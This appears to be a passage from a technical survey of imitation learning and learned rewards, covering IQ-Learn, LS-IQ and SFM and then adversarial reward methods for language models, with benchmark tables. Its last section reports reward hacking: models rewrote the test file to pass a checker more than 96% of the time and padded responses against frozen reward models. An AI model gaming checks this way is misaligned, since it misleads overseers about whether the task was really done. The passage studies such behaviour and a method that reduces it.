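Suppose the critic's value is 2 for braking and 1 for accelerating, so the policy brakes with probability 0.73. The next state is worth 1.81 after braking and 0.69 after accelerating. With $\gamma = 0.9$, subtracting the discounted value of the next state gives a reward of $2 - 1.63 = 0.37$ for braking and $1 - 0.62 = 0.38$ for accelerating. The rewards are nearly equal, and the policy is more likely to brake because braking leads to a more valuable state.

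Since every $Q$ determines both a reward and the best policy for it, the two-player game becomes a single maximisation:

$$\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[r_Q - \frac{r_Q^2}{4\alpha}\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

The first term raises the reward on the expert's steps and penalizes large rewards by an amount that depends on $\alpha$. The second term lowers the policy's expected value from the starting states. Garg and colleagues proved that, with finite sets of states and actions, this objective has a single maximum, which is also the solution of the original game.

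The recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones on Hopper, but demonstrations alone do not determine them. In the braking example, adding 1 to both of the critic's values leaves the policy unchanged, raises both rewards by 1 and lowers the reward for entering that state by 0.9. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* shows that, without its penalty, the objective has the same value under all such shifts. The penalty favours small rewards, which may not be the expert's. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they don't transfer easily to a changed environment.

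ValueDICE, an earlier method, also learns a critic but trains the policy adversarially against it. With one demonstration per task, the average returns were as follows.

| Task | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
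| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

On three Atari games, with 20 demonstrations each, IQ-Learn reached or approached the expert's score, while GAIL still played almost at random after a million steps.

### The contest inside the critic

In the continuous tasks in the table, an agent has infinitely many possible actions, so a program cannot add up $\exp Q$ over all of them. IQ-Learn therefore trains a second network to approximate $\pi_Q$. The critic's updates raise the objective and the policy's updates lower it, so training is again adversarial.

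This can bring back familiar problems of adversarial training. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) examines IQ-MPC, which combines IQ-Learn's objective with a learned model of the environment. On some tasks the critic became too good at separating expert from learner, and on others the agent reached expert-level performance but lost it as training continued. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) identifies a difficulty that arises even without a second network. Once the policy is written in terms of $Q$, the remaining function can be far from smooth, which is why IQ-Learn relies so heavily on regularisation.

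*LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) traced several failures to specific causes. IQ-Learn's original code contains two variants, used on different tasks. The variant that follows the objective more directly did poorly on Hopper, Walker and a simulated Atlas robot, where falls can end an episode. It assigns zero value to everything after an episode ends, an error that DAC had corrected with absorbing states. In a small test where entering a forbidden area ended the episode, an agent with this error did not reach its goal consistently, while a corrected agent did.

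Their own method, LS-IQ (least squares inverse Q-learning), builds on a change that Garg and colleagues had made in practice, which was to penalise squared rewards on the learner's steps as well as the expert's. Zhou and colleagues later analysed a penalty of this kind in their work on faster learning rates. Al-Hafez and colleagues showed that, with equal weight on both kinds of step, it amounts to pulling the implied reward towards $1/c$ on the expert's steps and $-1/c$ on the learner's, where $c$ is the strength of the penalty. The best compromise is

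$$r^*(s,a) = \frac1c\cdot\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)} = \frac{2D(s,a) - 1}{c}.$$

In the lane example with $c = 1$, this gives 0.15 in the middle and −0.71 near the edge, the same scores that AMP's discriminator would ideally give. LS-IQ therefore still compares the expert with the learner, and its reward still changes as the learner improves, but the comparison takes place inside the critic.

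LS-IQ adds a limit on how far the critic can drift. With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, no return can lie outside −100 to 100, so LS-IQ clips the critic's targets to that range. It also gives every expert step a fixed target of 100 instead of one based on the critic's own predictions. This fixed target is biased, because once the learner matches the expert, the ideal reward is zero and so is the return. Al-Hafez and colleagues justify it only by intuition, but it improved performance significantly. The extra critics needed under their theory made little difference.

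LS-IQ matched or outperformed GAIL, GAIL with an information bottleneck, and IQ-Learn in tests with 1, 5, 10 or 25 demonstrations and five training runs per setting. Al-Hafez and colleagues tuned the penalty and the entropy bonus separately for each environment.

### Learned features with calculated weights

SFM, introduced by Jain and colleagues, reuses the weighted sum of features from 2004. A neural network turns each state into a list of features $\phi(s)$. In the version that worked best, the network learns features that help predict the next state from the current state and action, without comparing the expert with the learner.

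The *successor features* of a state-action pair are the discounted feature totals that the policy will collect from there on:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi(s_0) + \gamma\phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\phi(s_2) + \dots \,\big|\, s_0 = s,\; a_0 = a\big].$$

A second network learns the successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ the way a critic learns returns, with $\phi(s) + \gamma\psi(s',a')$ as its target. Their average over starting states and the policy's first actions gives the learner's feature expectations. The reward weights $w$ are the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's, up to scale, and the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$.

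Suppose two features total (6, 9) for the expert and (8, 7) for the learner, so $w = (-2, 2)$. In some state, the successor features are (7, 8) for braking and (9, 8) for accelerating. Braking is worth $-14 + 16 = 2$ and accelerating $-18 + 16 = -2$, so the policy takes a small step towards braking. The program then re-estimates the learner's totals and recalculates the weights, which shrink to zero as the totals converge.

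The second network's targets contain features and no reward, so changing the weights does not invalidate what it has learned, whereas DAC's critic has to adjust to each new discriminator. SFM also avoids DAC's comparison with a mixture of past policies by using an identity that recovers the *current* policy's totals from stored steps, whichever policy produced them.

Jain and colleagues tested SFM on ten simulated movement tasks, with one demonstration, a million practice steps and ten training runs per task. The table shows average returns on six of them. GAIfO is a version of GAIL whose discriminator receives successive states, "moment matching" uses single states, and OPOLO adds a model that predicts the expert's actions. Only IQ-Learn received the expert's actual actions.

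| Task | IQ-Learn | OPOLO | Moment matching | GAIfO | SFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 1 | 748 | 782 | 777 | 649 |
| Quadruped, run | 175 | 292 | 434 | 289 | 672 |
| Quadruped, walk | 172 | 392 | 845 | 656 | 760 |
| Walker, flip | 25 | 914 | 249 | 544 | 857 |
| Walker, run | 22 | 706 | 497 | 691 | 654 |
| Walker, walk | 25 | 739 | 725 | 793 | 917 |

SFM had the best score on six of the ten tasks, and its normalised average was 16% above its competitors'. IQ-Learn scored far below the near-expert results in its own paper. The tasks and experts differ, but a gap this large suggests that IQ-Learn's performance depends heavily on the task or on tuning.

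The adversarial methods' scores depended heavily on the learning algorithm. All the scores above for moment matching, GAIfO and SFM come from TD7, a stronger successor to TD3. On the quadruped's walking task, replacing TD7 with TD3 lowered the score for moment matching from 845 to 201 and for GAIfO from 656 to 347, but raised it for SFM from 760 to 829.

Jain and colleagues also replaced SFM's predictive features with features trained to separate expert from learner, but kept its formula for the weights. The new features did well, though not as well as the predictive ones, and training them required a gradient penalty and a decaying learning rate. SFM with predictive features needed no gradient penalty, even though its reward also kept changing. A changing reward is therefore not enough to cause instability, and the more likely cause is training a network to distinguish the expert from the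 current policy.

### Who chooses the reward now

The next table applies the three questions from the beginning of this reference to these methods.

| Method | Choice of features | Setting of weights | Changes while the policy trains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | A neural network, in training | The same network | Yes |
| PWIL | A person, through the distance; for images, a network trained beforehand | Each measurement's spread in the demonstrations | No, though it depends on earlier steps in the episode |
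| IQ-Learn and LS-IQ | The critic, in training | The critic | Yes |
| SFM | A neural network, mainly by predicting the next state | A formula, from expert and learner totals | Yes |

Researchers disagree about which methods to call "non-adversarial". *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) includes SFM in that group, but counts Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning among methods that learn from adversarial dynamics without stating a game. Yet both methods choose the weights that put the expert furthest ahead. In that sense SFM still has an adversary, but one that computes its weights for each new policy by subtraction.

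### Where adversarial methods still do better

DAC needed fewer environment interactions than PWIL on HalfCheetah, Ant and Reacher. Dadashi and colleagues argue that tuning a discriminator also takes interactions, which learning curves leave out. These extra interactions matter more to someone starting on a new robot than to someone who already has settings that work.

In the SFM experiments, an adversarial method scored best on four of the ten tasks: cheetah run, quadruped walk, walker run, and walker flip. OPOLO's lead on walker run and walker flip was larger than the spread between its training runs. With TD3, GAIfO scored higher than SFM on both cheetah tasks, including cheetah walk, where SFM had led with TD7.

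A more recent comparison is less favourable to GAIL. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) includes GAIL, PWIL and ValueDICE among its baselines. GAIL did best on the ShelfPlace task, but on every other task its training was highly unstable and its final success rate was low.

Chirra and colleagues describe the results of ValueDICE and IQ-Learn as mixed, with adversarial methods often equal or better, and add that ValueDICE and IQ-Learn are less flexible. One of their examples is learning without the expert's actions, which PWIL and SFM can do. LS-IQ can also do this by using a model to infer the missing actions, and its results were close to those with the real actions. Their other example is adding hand-written terms to the reward. AMP's designers could add a steering reward to the discriminator's score because the policy learns from a separate reward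 value at each step. IQ-Learn's critic learns without such a value, so adding a steering term means changing the training objective.

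## Language models: rewards learned from written demonstrations

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. A demonstration is an expert's written solution, and the expert is often a stronger language model. After each action the environment only adds the token to the text, so practice needs no robot or simulator, just the computing time to generate answers. Behavioural cloning is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for language models. The model learns to predict each token of the expert's solution, using the logarithmic loss that Foster and colleagues analysed.

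Some methods simplify the problem further by treating it as a contextual bandit, in which the whole response is one action and receives one reward. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) contrasts this with GAIL's step-by-step setting.

### Answer checkers and rubrics

The usual hand-specified reward is an answer checker, a program that returns 1 if the final answer matches a known answer or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. A rubric is a list of written criteria with weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the checker as a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1. A rubric resembles the weighted sums of 2004, but its weights don't come from comparing an expert with a learner.

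A checker tests only the final answer, so it would accept a correct answer reached through spurious steps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise such steps in mathematical reasoning.

All the reinforcement learning methods compared below use a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards of 3, 1, 1 and −1 have advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Adding 10 to every reward leaves these advantages unchanged, so the constant offsets that caused simulated cars to learn to crash have no effect here.

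### Scoring reasoning token by token

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a discriminator that can score every token of a solution. Their method is R-AIRL (reasoning adversarial inverse reinforcement learning). The discriminator is a language model with a new output layer, which estimates the probability $D_t$ that the text up to token $t$ belongs to a good solution. The reward is AIRL's formula, with extreme values cut off at a limit $\beta$:

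$$r_t = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\log\frac{D_t}{1-D_t},\,-\beta,\,\beta\Big).$$

The discriminator doesn't include the policy's own action probabilities, so AIRL's argument for separating the reward from the policy doesn't carry over.

The method has three versions. The sparse version scores only the last token, the interval version scores every fifteenth, and the dense version scores all of them. Tokens without a score take the next available one. R-AIRL then averages the rewards over the answer, so an answer doesn't get a higher reward just for being long. GRPO gives every token in the answer the same advantage, so even the dense reward only changes how the answer's overall score is calculated and doesn't single out a wrong token during policy training.

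After 250 warm-up steps for the discriminator, training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to each prompt.
2. The program sorts the text into two sets. The positive set contains the expert's solutions and any model answers that reach the expert's final answer. The negative set contains the other model answers and copies of the expert's solutions with errors inserted.
3. Both sets go into replay buffers that hold the 50 most recent batches, and the discriminator takes three training steps on samples from them.
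4. The discriminator scores the new answers, and the policy takes one GRPO step.

The three discriminator steps per policy step keep the reward from lagging behind the policy. For simulated bodies, by contrast, Orsini and colleagues often got their best results from a discriminator that learned far more slowly than the policy. Clipping seems to matter least. On a small Llama model, five clipping limits gave accuracies between 52% and 58%, and no limit gave 58%.

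The second step departs from ordinary adversarial imitation, which treats all of the learner's outputs as negative examples. The expert's final answer is usually right, so checking for agreement with it is much like checking for correctness. As Fanconi and colleagues say, R-AIRL needs no external verifier, but a program still has to decide whether two final answers agree.

They tested three models on school arithmetic (GSM8K), difficult multiple-choice questions from many fields (MMLU-Pro) and medical questions (MedReason). People wrote the GSM8K demonstrations, and language models wrote the others. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly in one attempt.

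| Dataset | Model | SFT | R-AIRL, sparse | R-AIRL, dense | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3 4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3 4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
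| MedReason | Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3 4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

Training with the checker beat the best version of R-AIRL in all nine cases, by 1.2 to 5.2 points. The sparse version beat SFT in seven, but only its gains on GSM8K, about 14 to 16 points, are clearly larger than the margins of error. The dense version could fail badly, as the 38.4% shows. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to classification errors on individual tokens, which make the reward noisier. For every method, they chose which checkpoint to keep from each run by its accuracy on validation questions, so even the runs trained without a checker relied on one at that stage.

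A token-level reward can locate a mistake in a solution, which a checker of final answers cannot do. Fanconi and colleagues inserted one error into correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the dense Llama discriminator, the drop came within one token of the error in 65.8% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. The test favours the discriminator, because it had trained on similar errors, such as altered numbers and flipped signs.

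The reward was also useful after training. When the discriminator picked the best of 16 answers, accuracy rose in 26 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and version. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the policy that had scored 38.4%.

### Comparing two answers

R-AIRL's agreement test needs final answers that a program can compare, which rules out tasks such as writing a poem. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, return to labels that depend only on who wrote the answer. Their method, RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation), gives a critic a question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. The critic is a language model that reasons in writing before it picks the expert's answer or declares a tie. The critic receives the policy's answer but not the reasoning behind it. The policy earns a full reward if the critic mistakes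 its answer for the expert's, and a partial reward for a tie.

The tie option matters late in training, once the two answers are equally good. Without it, the critic would have to guess, and the policy's reward would become random. RARO also draws half of the critic's examples from a buffer of all past answers. Without the buffer, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks for fooling the critic. A single network serves as both policy and critic, which saves memory.

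For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, a general mathematics dataset, removing the tie option lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%. Removing the buffer lowered it to 35.4%, about the same as SFT.

The next table compares RARO with SFT, with the best of three other methods that use no checker, and with a method that uses one. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. The poetry row gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 judged the model's poem better than the expert's.

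| Task | Model size | SFT | Best other method | RARO | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5B | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath | 1.5B | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath | 3B | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath | 7B | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry | 7B | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | – |

RARO came within 3.3 points of training with the checker on Countdown, where a little arithmetic is enough to verify an answer. It fell 6.7 to 9.6 points short on DeepMath, where verifying an answer can mean solving the problem again. We would expect this larger gap if the learned reward is only as good as the critic's ability to check answers. RARO also needed more training rounds on Countdown than training with the checker did, because the critic's reward isn't useful until it learns to tell the demonstrations from the model's answers. On poetry, the rewards and the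 validation score oscillated during training.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, use a discriminator to copy a commercial model that gives out its text but not its token probabilities. In their method, GAD (generative adversarial distillation), the discriminator reads the prompt and a complete response and gives a single score $d$. Training lowers

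$$-\log \sigma\big(d(\text{teacher}) - d(\text{student})\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

so the discriminator learns to rank the teacher's response above the student's for the same prompt. The student's reward is its own score.

The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, supplied about 200,000 responses. Ye and colleagues first warmed up both the student and the discriminator for one pass through the data, so that neither would be too strong for the other. They trained the student by SFT and the discriminator on the student's responses. GPT-4o graded each response against a reference answer, with 50 meaning equal quality. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered a 7B student's score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below SFT's 49.2.

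A 14B student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after SFT and 52.1 after GAD, while the teacher scored 51.7. But the GAD student's responses averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher's, so the discriminator evidently had not made the student match the teacher's length. A judge biased toward long answers would give GAD a higher score. Human raters also preferred GAD to SFT in most comparisons, so length bias in GPT-4o can't fully explain GAD's higher score.

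GAD's discriminator trains only against the current student. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) instead take half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons. The student still learns only from new responses.

Their example has two kinds of response, A and B. The teacher writes A 80% of the time and the current student 20%. The ideal score for each kind is the logarithm of the teacher's share divided by the student's, up to a constant, so A scores 2.77 more than B. If recent versions of the student wrote A half the time, mixing their responses equally with the current student's reduces the gap to 2.01. A still scores higher, but a temporary change in the student affects the scores less.

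With the same amount of discriminator training, this raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, across two students and three judges. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times. When Ma and colleagues reran GAD, it scored 0.1 to 2.4 points higher than SFT, depending on the student and the judge.

### Style or correctness

A discriminator can use any difference between the expert's text and the model's, and differences in length, layout and word choice are often easier to detect than a mistake in the argument. Discriminators in robotics failed in a similar way when they learned to recognise the starting positions of irrelevant blocks.

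Fanconi and colleagues measured the effect by removing the agreement test from R-AIRL. A 3B Qwen model answered 31% of GSM8K questions correctly without the test and 56% with it. The reward's correlation with correctness was 0.18 without the test and 0.47 with it. Adding the corrupted expert solutions raised the correlation with correctness to 0.54 and greatly reduced the correlation with format. The corruptions made the reward more useful for choosing among finished answers but hardly changed the trained policy's accuracy.

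Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, found the same split between style and correctness in bug fixing. They had 22,000 examples of human repairs to short Python programs. A model that trained only on the discriminator's reward learned to make small edits, as people do, but its fixes were no more often correct. A model that trained only on the unit tests fixed more bugs but tended to rewrite the whole program, even though the prompt told it not to. Their own method, VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), multiplies the two rewards:

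$$r = \text{checker's verdict (0 or 1)} \times D.$$

Only correct fixes receive a reward, and the reward is higher if the fix resembles a human's. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as human edits.

RARO's results in mathematics are a counterexample, because accuracy improved even though the critic's only training signal was who wrote each answer. This is probably because the critic can work through the problem. When the same critic didn't write out its reasoning, the policy reached 35.9% accuracy on DeepMath, no better than SFT. Hiding the policy's reasoning from the critic also removes a lot of text whose style could reveal the author.

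VARL's designers likewise decide what the discriminator can read. In story writing, a discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Damani and colleagues instead gave the discriminator a short description of each story's plot, style and tone, written by another language model. Training became steadier, and the reward for story quality rose. A person had chosen what the descriptions would cover, so the features were again partly specified by hand.

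### Tasks without a checker

A designer can write a reward for poems, stories and everyday conversation even though they have no answer key. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) compares one such reward, the average of a language model's grades for helpfulness and harmlessness, with a reward whose weights are learned from demonstrations.

Their method, PARED (projected alignment reward estimated from demonstrations), describes each response by eight named features: the two grades, the response's length, and the shares of several topics. A simple classifier learns weights for these features, their squares and their products by separating the expert's responses from the policy's. This resembles Abbeel and Ng's method, in which a person lists the features and the algorithm weights them. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half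 for children, and each audience had its own weights.

A judge model then compared each trained policy with the model before this training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won, excluding ties.

| Model and starting point | SFT alone | Fixed average of two grades | PARED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, original model | 79.0 | 72.4 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after SFT | 79.0 | 73.8 | 85.8 |
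| Gemma 3 4B, after SFT | 50.1 | 75.9 | 61.8 |

After SFT, learned weights scored 12 points higher than the fixed reward on Qwen but 14 points lower on Gemma. PARED's classifier could separate Gemma's responses from the expert's about as well at the end of training as at the start, so the policy had made little progress in matching the features. When the number of demonstrations was cut from 4,000 to 500, SFT on Qwen fell from 79.0% to 57.9%. PARED from the original model fell only from 72.1% to 64.6%, which put it ahead of SFT, while PARED after SFT fell from 85.8% to 65.5%.

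### Exploiting either kind of reward

A checker rewards any answer that passes its test, even a wrong one. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model has to replace every digit in a string according to a rule, but a deliberately weak checker tests only the last replacement. An answer in which only the last replacement is right earns the same reward as a fully correct one, so the reward does not favor the correct answer.

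Damani and colleagues used a task with a flaw that is easier to exploit. The model writes a program that solves an arithmetic puzzle and returns it together with the file that tests it. The checker runs the returned test file, so the model can pass by rewriting the test. After SFT and training on this checker, models cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. With VARL, they cheated 1% of the time, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

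Cheating appeared in 10% of the demonstrations. Suppose 90% of the policy's passing answers cheat. The ideal discriminator then gives a cheating answer a $D$ of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.1, and an honest one 0.9, so the honest answer's reward is nine times as large. If the policy's cheating rate fell to 10%, both would get 0.5 and the discriminator would no longer discourage cheating. The measured rate of 1% is lower than this calculation predicts. Demonstrations with more cheating would presumably offer less protection.

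Learned rewards can also be exploited if they stop changing. When Ye and colleagues froze GAD's discriminator, the student began writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps, far longer than the teacher's. When the discriminator kept training, GAD ran for thousands of steps without this happening.

Wiliński and colleagues saw the same failure and traced it to a named feature, response length. Their frozen classifier gave length a positive weight, and the policy's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By then, the classifier usually rated the policy's responses as more expert-like than the expert's. Refitting the weights during training kept responses near 648 tokens and raised the share of comparisons won from 58.1% to 85.8%. Removing length from the features worked almost as well. With the other seven features, the frozen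 reward reached 83.7% and the refitted one 84.6%.
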